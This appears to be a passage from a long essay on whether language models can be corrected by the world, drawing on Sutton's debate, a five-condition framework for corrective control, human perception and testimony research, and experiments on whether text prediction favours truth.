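Sutton rejected using a language model as a prior in 2025, but sounded more relaxed about it in a 2026 interview with Sequoia Capital. He said that prior knowledge and learning "should be friends", but that in practice people attached to human knowledge tend to neglect learning. Javed was content with any amount of pretraining as long as the model keeps learning afterwards. Sutton and Javed still wouldn't build on an existing language model, because their method requires a network to learn from the start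 how fast each weight should change. Patel concedes that current models don't learn on the job. If language models reach human-level intelligence first, he expects the systems they build to follow Sutton's vision. He and Sutton now disagree mostly about whether language models or systems like Sutton's will get there first.

### The arrangement

Reynolds still requires correction by the world but does not require the model itself to learn from it. Reynolds assesses the "arrangement", meaning the model together with any prompts, records, tools, sensors, checkers and reviewers that can affect its output on a given task.

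Sequoia's hosts told Javed that some companies train self-driving cars mainly in simulation. Javed replied that engineers find out where the simulation differs from the road and then fix it, so the engineers are learning from the world rather than the agent. Javed regards this as a defect, but on Reynolds's terms the cars, the simulator and the engineers form one arrangement that can correct itself, though slowly. Silver and Sutton's paper is closer to this view than Sutton's complaints about frozen weights suggest, because a footnote allows an agent to adapt by any means, including feedback that enters its context.

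Reynolds calls an output answerable to a fact if a mismatch between the two can affect whether the arrangement produces, accepts or withdraws the output. A model gets derivative answerability from inherited constraint, provided that the corrections behind its training text were meant to get the facts right rather than to please an audience. Live answerability needs a way for a mismatch to have that effect now, which training can't provide once the weights are fixed.

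Reynolds expects inheritance to preserve general patterns better than particulars. A text-only model can therefore write competently about a well-documented field and still invent the quotations, author lists and identifiers that readers need for checking the rest.

### Five conditions for correction

An open path may still not lead to a better answer. For "corrective control", Reynolds's name for the capacity behind live correction, an arrangement has to meet five conditions:

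1. **Access to the target:** differences in the facts make a difference to something the arrangement receives.
2. **Detectability:** the arrangement can register a mismatch against a standard it can consult.
3. **An independent check:** the check doesn't simply repeat the error behind the answer.
4. **Attribution:** the mismatch is specific enough to guide a response.
5. **Effective uptake:** the response can improve the answer in time.

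All five conditions must lie on one connected path. Each has a minimum and can be met to different degrees above it, but Reynolds does not add these degrees into a score. One arrangement ranks above another only if it does at least as well on every condition and better on at least one.

| Condition | One-shot citation | Code run against tests | Thermometer with ignored alerts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access | No | Yes, for the cases tested | Yes |
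| Detectability | No | Yes | Yes |
| Independent check | No | Depends on who wrote the tests | Yes |
| Attribution | No | Yes, if the message is specific | Yes |
| Effective uptake | No | Yes | No |

When a text-only model writes a citation in one go, it receives nothing that depends on whether the cited paper exists. The first condition therefore fails and the others have nothing to apply to, although the citation may still happen to be correct. Asking the model whether it is sure provides little check, because the second reply draws on the same weights. If the user searches a library catalogue, finds no such paper and tells the model, all five conditions can hold, but only for a system that includes the user.

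A test can expose a mistake in a model's code only if the test doesn't share the mistake. Suppose a model writes a function that gives the number of days in a year, and it treats every fourth year as a leap year. A test checks for 365 days in 1900, the function returns 366, and the error message gives the year and both numbers. The model can then fix the rule before anyone uses the function. But if the model wrote the test from the same mistaken rule, the test requires 366 and the function passes. Tests also cover only the cases that somebody thought of, so only some of the function's results are subject to live correction.

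In Reynolds's thermometer example, a separately calibrated monitor raises a correct alert whenever the thermometer drifts, but the staff ignore every alert. Reynolds counts the staff as part of the arrangement and so concludes that it lacks the capacity for uptake, not that it has the capacity and seldom uses it. This seems debatable, since the staff could respond tomorrow. If they acted on one alert in fifty, the capacity would presumably exist, though it would make little difference to patients. The two rates Reynolds wants researchers to measure are more useful here: how often an arrangement repairs an existing mismatch, and how often it interferes with a correct answer.

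### What training against a checker leaves behind

All five conditions can hold during training with verifiable rewards, since the mismatches that the checker finds change the weights. Reynolds gives this kind of training more credit than training on people's approval, because the corrections it leaves in the weights came from an independent standard. Training with verifiable rewards can make a model much more accurate.

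But if developers release the model without the checker, nothing detects its new mistakes, even in a skill that the checker covered thousands of times. The checker also never covered some facts. Using a checker to train a model to multiply without error, for example, doesn't give it today's exchange rate.

A model can therefore become more accurate without becoming more correctable. Suppose such training has cut one model's error rate on tax questions to 1%. An older model gets 20% wrong, but a reviewer repairs nine in ten of its errors without spoiling any right answers. That leaves 2% wrong, still more than the newer model gets wrong without a reviewer. Then the government changes a tax rate, and both models get every question that depends on the new rate wrong. The older model's reviewer has read the new law and reduces the errors on these questions to 10%. The newer model's error rate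 on them stays at 100% until someone retrains it or gives it the new rate.

### Where an arrangement ends

A critic could object that anyone can reach the conclusion they want by choosing what to include in the arrangement. If a hospital chatbot suggests a dose, its answer is open to correction when the arrangement includes the pharmacist who will check it, but not when it includes only the model's weights. Someone could even include the whole medical profession.

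Reynolds replies that the boundary is causal. A reviewer belongs to the arrangement only if the review can still affect what happens to the answer within a period stated in advance. The pharmacist counts if the prescription reaches the pharmacy before the patient takes the drug, but a journal article that identifies the mistake next year doesn't count for that patient. Reynolds gives an example from writing the paper, when a coding agent reported that some sources were unavailable. Directing it to a local library of references changed the arrangement by adding a path to those sources.

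The assessor still chooses the period allowed for correction. A newspaper that prints corrections once a week can correct a report within a month but not within an hour. Both verdicts are true, and the choice does harm only if the assessor hides it or makes it after seeing the results, which Reynolds rules out. The reply succeeds, but it rules out any general verdict on a named model. The same chatbot may be correctable in a hospital but not when a patient uses it on a phone at midnight. That seems right, since the patient with the phone is in more danger.

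### Predictions and tests

Reynolds's framework implies that a new path should help only with tasks that need it. Retrieval, which puts documents into the model's context, should help with questions that written records can answer. A camera should help a model recognise objects but not take calibrated measurements. Sampling several answers and keeping the most common one should make a model more consistent without connecting it to any new facts. RLHF should improve a model's conversational manner more than its accuracy, except where the raters have checked facts.

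These predictions are largely untested. Reynolds proposes an experiment in which a medical system gets either a retrieval tool or a measuring tool, then answers questions about clinical guidelines and questions about particular patients. If retrieval alone helped equally with both kinds of question, that would count against the distinction between the paths. But the expected result would prove little, as Reynolds admits. The simpler theory that a system does better when it has the relevant information predicts the same result.

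A second proposed test compares two checkers that are equally accurate and have the same information. One is related to the model that writes the answers, and the other was trained separately. Reynolds predicts that the separately trained checker will be more useful because its errors overlap less with the model's.

Whether a separate checker is worth more than a related one depends on what happens after it flags an answer. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 answers are wrong, and that each checker misjudges 100 answers. The related checker catches 20 of the wrong answers, misses 80, and flags 20 right ones. The separate checker catches 90, misses 10, and flags 90 right ones. If a person reviews every flagged answer, the separate checker is far better. If the questions are yes-or-no and every flag reverses the answer, both checkers leave exactly 100 mistakes. The separate checker is better when a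 false alarm does less harm than a missed error, so Reynolds is right to ask for the rates of both.

So far, Reynolds has tried the planned analysis only on simulated data. In one simulated world, the framework has an advantage by design. In the others, it adds nothing, the measurements are too noisy for it to help, or it predicts repairs better without improving the choice of remedy. These simulations show that the analysis could count against the framework, and Reynolds states in advance that the framework loses if a simpler model predicts new cases equally well. This answers the objection that the framework can't be refuted, but it isn't evidence for the framework. It is hard to deny that a system can't respond to facts that never reach it. The five-part framework is a reasonable proposal, but it hasn't yet been shown to predict anything better than its rivals.

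### Knowledge without a live check

If people had to check a claim against the world to know it, they would know rather little. Most people who know that Canberra is Australia's capital have never checked. Other claims are hard for anyone to check. In *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, Wei gives the example of a diet of only bison and broccoli, which is quick to propose but would take years to test on a general population.

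This is a serious problem for Sutton's principle of 2001, which requires a system to verify its knowledge itself. No person does that for more than a small part of what they know. Reynolds's account avoids the problem because it doesn't make correction a condition of truth or knowledge. It allows that in frontier science and remote history few paths connect a claim to the facts, and that errors may be discovered late. It also allows that proof can correct mathematics without observation. On this account, people and models are both harder to correct on some subjects than on others.

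Historians and language models still differ in how they respond to new evidence. If an archaeologist publishes an inscription that contradicts an accepted date for one of Caesar's campaigns, historians can change the date in their books, and next year's readers will learn the new one. A model with fixed weights and no search tool will keep giving the old date, but so will a person who read the old book and never opens another, as is true of many people for most of history. It is fairer to compare a model on its own with that reader than with the historical profession.

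Wei adds that people can sometimes do the slow part of a check in advance. Preparing an answer key for a mathematics competition takes work, but anyone can then check a final answer at a glance. This helps only with questions that somebody has foreseen, not with one such as how much lead is in a particular kitchen's water.

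## How far perception and action hold human beliefs to the facts

Sutton, like Quattrociocchi and colleagues, contrasts language models with people, who discover their mistakes by perceiving and acting in the world. How soon they do so depends on the mistake. Someone who reaches for a cup and misses it knows within a second, but a person can believe for eighty years that Napoleon was unusually short (he was about average height for a Frenchman of his time) without seeing or doing anything that reveals the error.

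### Pointing through prisms

The fast kind of correction starts from a prediction. When you move your eyes, the image on the retina shifts, yet the room seems to stay still. If you gently push the side of one eye with a finger, the room appears to jump. The usual explanation is that the brain uses a copy of each command it sends to the muscles to predict the resulting sensory input. The finger moves the eye without any such command, so the brain has no prediction to cancel the image's movement.

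Prism adaptation, a method Hermann von Helmholtz developed in the nineteenth century, shows what happens when such predictions are wrong. As Petitet, O'Reilly and O'Shea describe it in *Towards a neuro-computational account of prism adaptation* (2018), a volunteer puts on glasses that shift the view by, say, 10° to the right, and points quickly at a target. The first attempts land too far to the right, but the volunteer sees the error and soon points as accurately as before. When the glasses come off, the volunteer misses to the left.

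A simple rule reproduces this pattern:

new correction = old correction + b × last error

If b is 0.3, the errors are 10°, 7°, 4.9°, 3.4° and so on, falling below 0.3° by the eleventh attempt. By then the volunteer is correcting by almost 10°, so the first attempt without glasses misses by that much in the opposite direction.

Real after-effects are smaller than the full shift. *Visuomotor adaptation needs a validation of prediction error by feedback error* measured one of 33.5% of a 14° shift, and mentions earlier results of 40–80%. The traditional explanation is that people correct themselves in two ways. Petitet and colleagues, who want to replace it with a more mathematical account, illustrate it with a rifle whose telescopic sight is off by 10°. The rifleman can aim 10° to the other side, which works at once, or realign the sight, which takes longer. On this account, only the correction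 that resembles realigning the sight remains when people take the glasses off.

When a chatbot applies a user's correction until the conversation ends, it does something like aiming off, but nothing like the realignment happens while its weights are fixed.

Seeing another person's mistakes can also produce the correction. In *Seeing Your Error Alters My Pointing*, volunteers watched from a first-person viewpoint as an examiner's arm repeatedly landed to the right of its targets. They did no pointing while watching, but afterwards they showed a leftward after-effect, mostly in where they felt the middle of their body to be.

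### The kitten carousel

In 1963, Richard Held and Alan Hein tested whether an animal has to move itself to learn to use its eyes. They raised kittens in the dark and put pairs of them in a lit carousel for three hours a day. One kitten walked while a mechanism carried the other, so both saw much the same things. Held and Hein then tested the kittens on a visual cliff, a sheet of glass with a shallow floor under one side and an apparent drop under the other. The kittens that had walked could tell the two sides apart, but those that had been carried showed no sign of doing so.

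*Rediscovering Richard Held* (Bermejo, Hüg and Di Paolo, 2020) describes a follow-up experiment in which Held's group let kittens walk with one eye open and carried them with the other eye open. The kittens passed the tests with the eye they had used while walking and failed with the eye they had used while being carried, which rules out a general fear of moving as the cause of the failures. Kittens that were carried at first and allowed to walk later also needed more hours to learn a simple visual skill than kittens that had always walked.

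A language model in pretraining looks a lot like the passenger because it receives a stream it can't influence, which was Sutton's complaint about tokens. The comparison would even count against Patel's claim that imitation gives a head start, since the passengers' early experience slowed them down.

But other researchers had trouble repeating the result. One team gave some passenger kittens toy racing cars to watch, and gave others a switch that drove their cart when they lifted their heads. The kittens that paid more attention to their surroundings because of this could detect the drop, though they had never walked through the scene. The original passengers may have stopped paying attention. *Where Is the Action in Perception?* mentions another possibility, that they saw depth but had not learned to connect what they saw to their leg movements. That would support LeCun's point about physical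 skills. Neither explanation implies that a passive learner can't discover how the world is laid out.

### Experience that teaches the wrong lesson

Pointing is an easy case because the error is visible, immediate and unambiguous. The psychologist Robin Hogarth called learning environments like this "kind" and others "wicked". *The Two Settings of Kind and Wicked Learning Environments*, which he wrote with Tomás Lejarraga and Emre Soyer in 2015, defines an environment as kind if the information people learn from closely matches the situation where they apply it, and wicked if it doesn't.

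Hogarth and colleagues retell a story about a New York physician of the early twentieth century who was famous for diagnosing typhoid before anyone else could. He believed the tongue showed signs of the disease, so he felt his patients' tongues before making his predictions. His predictions always came true because he carried typhoid from one patient to the next on his hands. He had plenty of feedback, but it would have looked much the same whether or not tongues reveal typhoid.

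Missing cases can do the same damage. Suppose 80 of 100 applicants would do a job well, and the firmness of their handshakes has nothing to do with it. A recruiter who hires the 20 applicants with the firmest handshakes will get about 16 good employees and may conclude that the method works. The recruiter never sees that about 64 of the 80 rejected applicants would have done the job just as well. Collins points out in *Expertise* that recruiters often don't even find out how the people they chose turned out, and that judges get no quick feedback on their parole decisions.

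Kahneman and Klein (2009), in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise*, tried to identify when an expert's intuition deserves trust. Daniel Kahneman was known for documenting errors of intuition, while Gary Klein had studied firefighters who made good decisions in seconds. They agreed on two requirements: the environment has to be predictable enough, and the expert has to have had the chance to learn its regularities. Poker is predictable enough because good play wins money over thousands of hands, even though it can lose any one of them. A nurse who suspects an infection in a newborn can learn from the blood test, which soon comes back. Someone picking shares gets quick results too, but has little to learn from them because past prices and company news predict so little.

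Kahneman and Klein also concluded that how confident experts feel is a poor guide to whether they are right. This narrows one of the seven fault lines, the claim that people can notice when they are unsure.

Philip Tetlock collected predictions from 284 experts on politics and economics over about two decades, and they did worse than simple rules such as assuming that current trends will continue. The experts had bodies, careers and reputations, but they lacked quick, clear results to learn from.

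### Beliefs that cost nothing

A driver who is wrong about the brakes suffers the consequences at the next junction, but a voter's mistake about how a tariff affects prices has consequences only if that one vote decides the election, which almost never happens. Anthony Downs argued in 1957 that voters therefore have little reason to inform themselves, and Bryan Caplan later added that they have little reason to give up a false belief they enjoy.

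Democrats and Republicans in the United States give different answers to factual questions, such as whether inflation rose under Reagan. In 2015, John Bullock and colleagues found that small payments for correct answers, and for admitting to not knowing, sharply reduced the gap. So without payment, as in ordinary conversation, part of the gap came from people supporting their party rather than reporting what they believed, and many respondents claimed to know more than they did.

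False beliefs about history are even less likely to have consequences for the people who hold them. A historian might correct someone who is wrong about Napoleon, but that correction comes from another person and works only if that person is right. If a group of friends all share the mistake, social pressure encourages them to keep believing it.

### Fitness and truth

The cognitive scientist Donald Hoffman makes the more radical claim that natural selection doesn't favour true perceptions even of cups and tables. Selection favours whatever helps an animal reproduce. Male jewel beetles in Australia tried to mate with brown beer bottles, because "brown, shiny and dimpled" had always been a good enough guide to finding a female. Hoffman compares perception to the icons on a computer screen, which are useful because they hide the machine's workings.

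Here is a small version of the argument. An animal has to choose between two pools, each holding between 1 and 8 litres with equal probability. Too little water leaves it thirsty, and too much is dangerous:

| Litres | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value to the animal | 0 | 2 | 6 | 8 | 8 | 6 | 2 | 0 |

Suppose the animal's senses can give only two signals. If the signals mean "small" (1–4 litres) and "large" (5–8), they accurately reflect the quantity but don't help the animal choose, since both kinds of pool are worth 4 on average. If they mean "good" (3–6) and "bad" (everything else), good pools are worth 7 on average and bad ones 1. An animal that picks a good pool whenever there is one averages 5.5 rather than 4, so its descendants take over. Hoffman and colleagues have proved a theorem of this kind and argue that it applies to perception in general.

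A common objection is that Hoffman's argument undermines itself, because biologists learned about evolution and beetles by looking. Hoffman answers that the theorem is mathematics and doesn't depend on observation. That is true of the theorem, but the claim that real animals evolved under the conditions it assumes does depend on observation.

A better reply is that animals have more than one need. The philosopher Manolo Martínez and the psychologist Marlene Berke have each developed this reply with models. Suppose this animal also bathes, and more water is always better for bathing. The "good" and "bad" pools both hold 4.5 litres on average, so the signal that was useful for drinking doesn't help the animal choose a pool for bathing. To choose well for both purposes, it needs to distinguish three ranges, 1–2, 3–6 and 7–8 litres, and the signals for these ranges follow the order of the true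 quantity. If the animal had other needs as well, it would have to make finer distinctions.

Hoffman is right that consequences select only for the distinctions that affect success, which is also why the taxi networks trained on efficient routes learned so little of the map. Human perception serves so many purposes that it probably ends up close to the truth about medium-sized objects nearby. A belief that serves one purpose, such as getting along with one's neighbours, is under much less pressure to be true.

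### What blind people know about colour

John Locke thought that someone born blind could learn to say that marigolds are yellow and still think yellow is a texture. Psychologists have since tested how much words can make up for a missing sense.

In *The Meaning of Vision-Related Terms To A Blind Child*, Landau and Gleitman (1984) told a blind three-year-old to touch a table, and she tapped it. When they told her to look at it, she ran her hands all over the surface. She also understood that other people look in a different way. To show her mother something, she held it up at a distance, and to hide it, she put her body between it and her mother. Bedny (2019) describes another of Landau and Gleitman's observations, in which a blind four-year-old named Kelly hid an object in her pocket so that her mother couldn't see it.

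Landau and Gleitman also studied how a child could learn this. The mother tended to say "look" when an object was within reach, but she used "play" and "put" at such moments too. She used these verbs in different kinds of sentences, though. She would say "Let's see if Granny's home" but never "Let's put if Granny's home". These sentence patterns, together with the nearness of objects, were enough to tell all her common verbs apart. A language model can learn from the same sort of sentence patterns, but it has no nearby objects to learn from.

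Blind adults can learn a lot about how animals look from words. Kim, Elli and Bedny (2019), in *Knowledge of animal appearance among sighted and blind adults*, asked blind and sighted people to sort 30 animals by appearance. The two groups' sortings correlated at 0.81 for shape, 0.77 for skin texture and only 0.35 for colour. Sighted people found colour the easiest feature to put into words, so if blind people had mainly memorised descriptions, the groups should have agreed most about colour. Kim and colleagues think blind people work out an animal's appearance from what kind of animal it is. For example, their participants gave bats the texture of mammals and the shape of birds.

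*Blind and sighted people understand colour similarly* (Barratt, 2021) summarises a follow-up study in which only half of the blind participants named yellow as a common colour for bananas. But the blind participants, like the sighted ones, expected two bananas or two stop signs to be the same colour, but not two books. Both groups also reasoned in the same way about objects from an imaginary island, which neither group had seen.

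Hauptman, Keil and colleagues, in *Learning visual appearance from language is mediated by causal intuitive theories* (2025), added a text-only version of GPT-4 to the comparison and asked how many colours objects such as a fairy-tale book and an instruction manual would have. Individual blind people's estimates correlated at 0.59 with the sighted average, compared with 0.72 for other sighted people. GPT-4's estimates correlated at about 0.5 with those of both groups. A blind participant explained that bright colours in a fairy-tale book catch a child's attention. GPT-4, which had never seen an instruction manual, justified its answer about manuals with "Most I've seen usually have a base color".

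GPT-4 does better than the blind participants on simple colour facts, although text-only models are poor at rating sensory experience. For example, it gives pink as the colour of axolotls, presumably because people mention this somewhere in its training text.

Blind people don't pick up everything that sighted people do. *Haptic Compensation in Blind People's Conceptual Representations* notes that in the animal study only sighted participants judged bears to be larger than cows. Blind people also have touch, hearing and a body, so the studies show only that language can make up for much of one missing sense. That is enough to refute Locke, but it doesn't show that language could make up for the absence of every sense.

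### Taking other people's word for it

Sighted people depend on words almost as much when they can't see the subject. You know your own date of birth only because others told you or wrote it down. Experts also rely on what others tell them. In 1985 the philosopher John Hardwig discussed a physics paper with 99 authors, none of whom could have done all the work or checked all of it.

Philosophers disagree about why it is reasonable to trust what other people tell us. David Hume thought that experience has taught us that people's reports usually match the facts. Thomas Reid thought that we are built to believe what others tell us unless something makes us suspicious. Hume's answer has a difficulty, because the few reports that people check, such as directions to the station, aren't a fair sample of those they don't, such as the dates of the Roman emperors.

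Still, checking a few claims can help people decide whom to trust about others they can't check. In 2004, Melissa Koenig, Fabrice Clément and Paul Harris showed young children familiar objects, such as a ball, while one adult named them correctly and another named them wrongly. When the adults then gave different names for an unfamiliar object, the children tended to believe the one who had been right.

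This is an advantage over a learner that has only text, but it weakens as claims get further from what a person can check directly. A neighbour who is reliable about the bus timetable may be unreliable about vaccines. For most written sources, readers can't compare the claims with anything they have observed, so they rely on the source's reputation, which is also testimony.

### Do children learn by imitation?

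Patel argued against Sutton that children start by copying the people around them, much as a model starts by copying text, and learn from consequences later. Sutton disagreed completely, saying that infants wave their hands and move their eyes about without anyone showing them which movements to make. He said that squirrels don't go to school, and he called school an exception that theories of learning should ignore.

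A child can hear how "milk" should sound, but, as Sutton pointed out, nobody can show the child the muscle commands that produce it. The child has to try something, listen to the result and adjust, as in the prism experiments. Human imitation therefore involves trial and error that pretraining lacks, so it is a weaker precedent for pretraining than Patel supposed.

Sutton's evidence about infants has also held up fairly well. Andrew Meltzoff and Keith Moore reported in 1977 that newborns copy adults who stick out their tongues, but in 2016 Janine Oostenbroek and colleagues followed about a hundred babies through their first weeks and found no sign of this copying.

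Older children imitate even when it doesn't help them, contrary to Sutton's claim that psychologists know of "nothing like imitation". In 2005, Victoria Horner and Andrew Whiten showed children and young chimpanzees how to get a reward out of a transparent box, and included some steps that plainly did nothing. The chimpanzees tended to skip the useless steps, but the children copied them.

Patel then cited the anthropologist Joseph Henrich on why such copying might be sensible. Hunting seals in the Arctic takes many steps, from finding the seal to preparing the meat safely, and no one could work them all out alone. Each generation copies its elders and perhaps makes small changes. Sutton replied, "No, I think about it the same way," but called copying "a small thing" on top of trial and error. By then the two were disagreeing about emphasis, because Sutton wants to explain what people share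 with squirrels and Patel wants to explain how people got to the moon.

Another of Henrich's examples, bitter manioc, is stronger evidence against Sutton's position. This root crop contains compounds that release cyanide, and some Amazonian peoples scrape, grate, wash and boil it over several days. Boiling alone removes the bitter taste and prevents immediate illness, so someone who skipped the other steps would save a lot of work and notice nothing wrong. The poisoning would show up only after years, with no obvious cause. This is a wicked environment, and a person who trusts experience over the elders' recipe will come to harm. By following the recipe, the cook acts in line with a fact about cyanide that the cook doesn't know and can't detect.

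The world must have shaped the recipe over many generations, perhaps because families who kept to it stayed healthier. The cook inherits that constraint and benefits from it, just as a model benefits from chemists' measurements. If Sutton means that experience has to come in somewhere, the example fits his view, though the experience doesn't have to be the learner's own.

### Where a person is no better placed

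People keep learning from what happens to them, and they can choose to check something by looking. A text-only model with fixed weights can do neither, whatever text it was trained on. Those differences are in kind, but others are only in degree, because people also often rely on testimony, have misplaced confidence, and keep beliefs because nothing tests them.

How much perception and action hold human beliefs to the facts depends on the subject. They help a great deal with the cup on the table, the lead in the kitchen tap and any trade in which bad work soon shows. They help less in hiring and parole, where years of experience may add more confidence than accuracy. On the causes of inflation, a war on another continent or the reign of Diocletian, people could visit an archive, but few do. Most rely on text, as a language model does, and have read far less of it.

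Readers can sometimes spot a false claim about the physical world by comparing texts, without relying on their own physical experience. Herodotus wrote that the Persian king Xerxes invaded Greece in 480 BC with an army of several million. The German historian Hans Delbrück pointed out that an army corps of 30,000 men took up about 22 kilometres of road. A column of 4.2 million would therefore have been some 3,000 kilometres long, and its last men would have been leaving Susa, beyond the Tigris, as the first reached Thermopylae. Delbrück's service in the Franco-Prussian War may have led him to think of the road, but the length of a corps on the march was in the army's regulations, so anyone who had read those and Herodotus could have done the same calculation.

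## Whether learning to predict text favours truth

True statements agree with one another because they describe the same world, while mistakes have many different causes and usually don't agree with one another. Delbrück could catch Herodotus in an error because the size of an army, the space a soldier takes up and the length of a road have to be consistent. If training leads a network to whatever makes text easiest to predict, true statements might therefore have an advantage, even though nothing in the loss marks them as true.

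The Canberra calculation doesn't rule this out, because it considers only one question. Suppose a corpus contains thousands of multiplications, and half of the answers are wrong. One rule predicts all the right answers, including answers to multiplications that the corpus doesn't contain. If the wrong answers are random mistakes, no rule predicts them, and a network would have to memorise them one at a time. But if they follow a rule of their own, they should be as easy to learn as the right ones.

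### Splitting the vote

Part of the advantage that true answers have comes from the training text alone. Suppose half of the documents that answer some question are right, and the other half are divided equally among ten wrong answers. A model that only copies these frequencies gives the right answer a probability of 50% and each wrong answer 5%. If the software around the model always picks the most probable answer, it will be right every time, because no single wrong answer is as common as the right one.

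This probably explains some of the accuracy of chatbots, which can be right more often than the documents they learned from. But the model in this example doesn't favour the truth. If all the mistaken documents had given the same wrong answer, the right and wrong answers would be tied at 50%.

Vote-splitting also makes experiments hard to interpret. Researchers often show a model the right answer and one wrong answer, and check which of them it finds more probable. The model that copies frequencies wins every such comparison by 50 to 5, so it seems to have a strong preference for truth. To avoid this, Krestnikov (2026), in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, compared the right answer with all the possible wrong ones together:

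share = P(right answer) ÷ (P(right answer) + total P of all possible wrong answers)

For the model that copies frequencies, this share is 50% ÷ (50% + 10 × 5%), or 50%, and it stays the same however many errors make up the other 50% of answers. A share above 50% means the model gives the right answer more probability than its frequency in the corpus would justify.

### Problems solved once rightly and once wrongly

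Krestnikov trained small networks from scratch on 5,000 problems in arithmetic, factoring, equation solving and differentiation. Each problem appeared twice, once with a correct worked solution and once with a faulty one. For example, 3(2x + 5) − 4x simplifies to 2x + 15, and a faulty solution might end with 2x + 11.

In one version of the corpus, the errors were random. In another, all the faulty solutions to a given type of problem followed the same false rule, such as a(b + c) = ab + c, which turns the example into 2x + 5. A program listed every possible wrong solution and found 12 per problem on average for the random errors and one for the false rule.

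| Size of network (weights) | Share against random errors | Pairs won against random errors | Share against one false rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5 million | 18.6% | 71.7% | 43.5% |
| 12 million | 31.6% | 84.1% | 45.8% |
| 26 million | 44.1% | 89.2% | 46.4% |
| 86 million | 59.0% | 87.4% | 48.8% |

Networks of every size strongly favour the truth when judged by pairs, but only the largest favours it when judged by the share, and its margin is 9 points instead of 37. A second corpus with a different error generator gave almost the same share for a network of that size, 59.4%.

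The smaller networks were bad at mathematics and spread some of their probability over wrong answers that never occurred in training, so their low shares don't mean that they favoured errors. Krestnikov measured this effect by training networks on similar problems with no errors. These networks should have scored 100%, but the smallest scored only 64.1%, while the largest scored 99.7%.

Correct solutions had no advantage over solutions that followed a single false rule, whatever the network's size. The correct solutions' shares were slightly below 50% because the false ones were slightly shorter, and shorter strings tend to get higher probabilities. Among solutions of equal length, the correct ones' share was 49.3% for the largest network.

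Krestnikov got the same result with real text. He took 20,000 paragraphs from Wikipedia and made false versions in which every "France" became "Japan", every "Paris" became "Tokyo" and so on. Networks trained on equal amounts of both assigned the true version a higher probability in only 46–49% of new pairs. Pairs are a fair test here because each paragraph had only one false version, so probability wasn't divided among several false ones. Renaming things consistently keeps most of the relations between them, so this is much like swapping Canberra and Sydney in the loss calculation, but on a larger scale.

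Whether the errors were random or consistent also affected what the networks wrote. When the largest network solved new problems by always choosing the most probable token, it got 52.8% right after training with random errors and 35.5% right after training with the false rule. Vote-splitting may account for much of that gap, but a user would still benefit from the higher accuracy.

### The failure of the compression explanation

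The multiplication argument at the start of this section applies Sutskever's compression argument to errors. A rule takes up less room than a list of exceptions. If this is why truth has an advantage, the advantage should grow as the false system gets more complicated.

Krestnikov ran two experiments to show this, but neither did. One increased the number of false rules from one to ten, with the rule for each problem chosen at random. The right answer's share fell from 47.9% to 38.7%, even though it went from winning 47% of pairs to winning 90%. That rise looked like strong support in the first version of the paper, but it happened only because the remaining share was divided among more false rules.

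The other experiment used one false rule that added an error to the first multiplication in each problem. The rule took the size of the error from a table with 1, 4, 16 or 64 entries, so a longer table made the rule more complicated. In the largest network, the right answer's share was 55.6%, 51.9%, 52.6% and 51.3% respectively, when it should have risen with the length of the table. Krestnikov withdrew the claim, and now treats compression as the idea that motivated the work, not something it measured.

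The 55.6% figure is also odd because a table with one entry is a single consistent rule, yet the truth still had an advantage over it. So networks don't learn all consistent falsehoods equally well, and nobody knows which properties of a rule make the difference.

### Errors that a network can predict

In a further experiment, Krestnikov kept the list of possible wrong answers fixed and varied only the method of choosing among them. In one corpus, the choice was random. In another, it depended on the last digit of one of the numbers in the problem, which a network can learn. In two others, it depended on the sum of two or three digits, which is harder to learn. The networks in this experiment were larger, with 418 million to 3.08 billion weights.

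With random errors, the right answer's share was about 5 points above 50% at every network size. When one digit determined the error, the share was about 7 points below 50%. With the harder patterns, which Krestnikov tried on the two smallest of these networks, it was just under 50%. The share therefore seems to depend on whether the network can predict the mistake from the problem, not on how complicated the mistake is.

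The result shows that truth's small advantage disappeared when the errors became predictable, but not that the networks came to favour the false answers. When Krestnikov compared the right answer with only the wrong answer that the pattern picked out, the right answer still had 65% of the probability in a network with 474 million weights. Its share fell below 50% because of all the other wrong answers on the list, which may mean only that the network had learned the arithmetic less well. The corpora also contained different problems.

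Many errors outside mathematics are predictable in this way. If one newspaper always reports double the true crowd size at its own party's rallies, a model can learn to predict the true figure in other papers and the doubled figure in that one. The figure it gives a user then depends on which kind of text the conversation resembles.

### From TruthfulQA to truth directions

Researchers noticed early on that models repeat popular mistakes. TruthfulQA, a test by Stephanie Lin, Jacob Hilton and Owain Evans, consists of questions that many people get wrong, such as what happens if you swallow watermelon seeds. Models of the time often gave the popular wrong answer, and the largest were generally the least truthful. This makes sense if larger models are better at predicting what people write, including their mistakes.

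In 2024 Nitish Joshi and colleagues suggested how the same model could also be truthful. Under their persona hypothesis, a model learns to recognise types of author from their style and continues a text as its type of author would. Some types are more reliable than others, so a question in the style of an encyclopedia would get a more truthful answer than the same question in the style of a chain letter.

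Other researchers found that a linear probe on a network's internal activations can separate true statements from false ones, and that the same probe often works on several subjects. It puts "2 + 2 = 4" on one side and "The capital city of France is Rome" on the other. The direction from one side to the other is often called a truth direction. These results count against the claim by Quattrociocchi and colleagues that nothing inside a model distinguishes true statements from false ones.

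*Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues, 2025) suggests that training on prediction produces these encodings because false statements tend to occur together. Someone who writes that the moon landing was a hoax is more likely than most writers to go on to write that the Earth is flat. The writer's reliability is therefore a hidden state that helps with prediction, like the floor in the lift example.

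A model predicts text better if it can tell true passages from random ones, and the gain is easy to calculate in a simple case. Suppose a passage makes two statements, which are either both true or both picked at random from a very large number of possibilities. If half of all passages are true, knowing which kind a passage is lowers the average prediction loss on the second statement by 0.69 nats. If 99% are true, the reduction is only 0.06 nats, but over a large corpus even a small reduction affects the weights.

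Ravfogel and colleagues trained small networks on passages of this kind, 99% of them true. Within the first 1,000 batches, the networks memorised the right answers and gave them even after a false statement. The truth direction appeared after about 7,500 batches. At roughly the same time, the networks began to assign a lower probability to the right answer when the first statement was false. When the training text contained no false passages, no truth direction formed.

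So the networks came to represent truth partly because doing so helped them predict falsehoods. A similar effect appears in Llama 3, a real language model with 8 billion weights. When Ravfogel and colleagues put two false sentences before a factual one, the probability of the right answer was about 4.5 times lower than after two true sentences. Pushing the model's activations towards the "true" side raised that probability again. The model still had the right answer available but gave it a lower probability because the preceding sentences were false.

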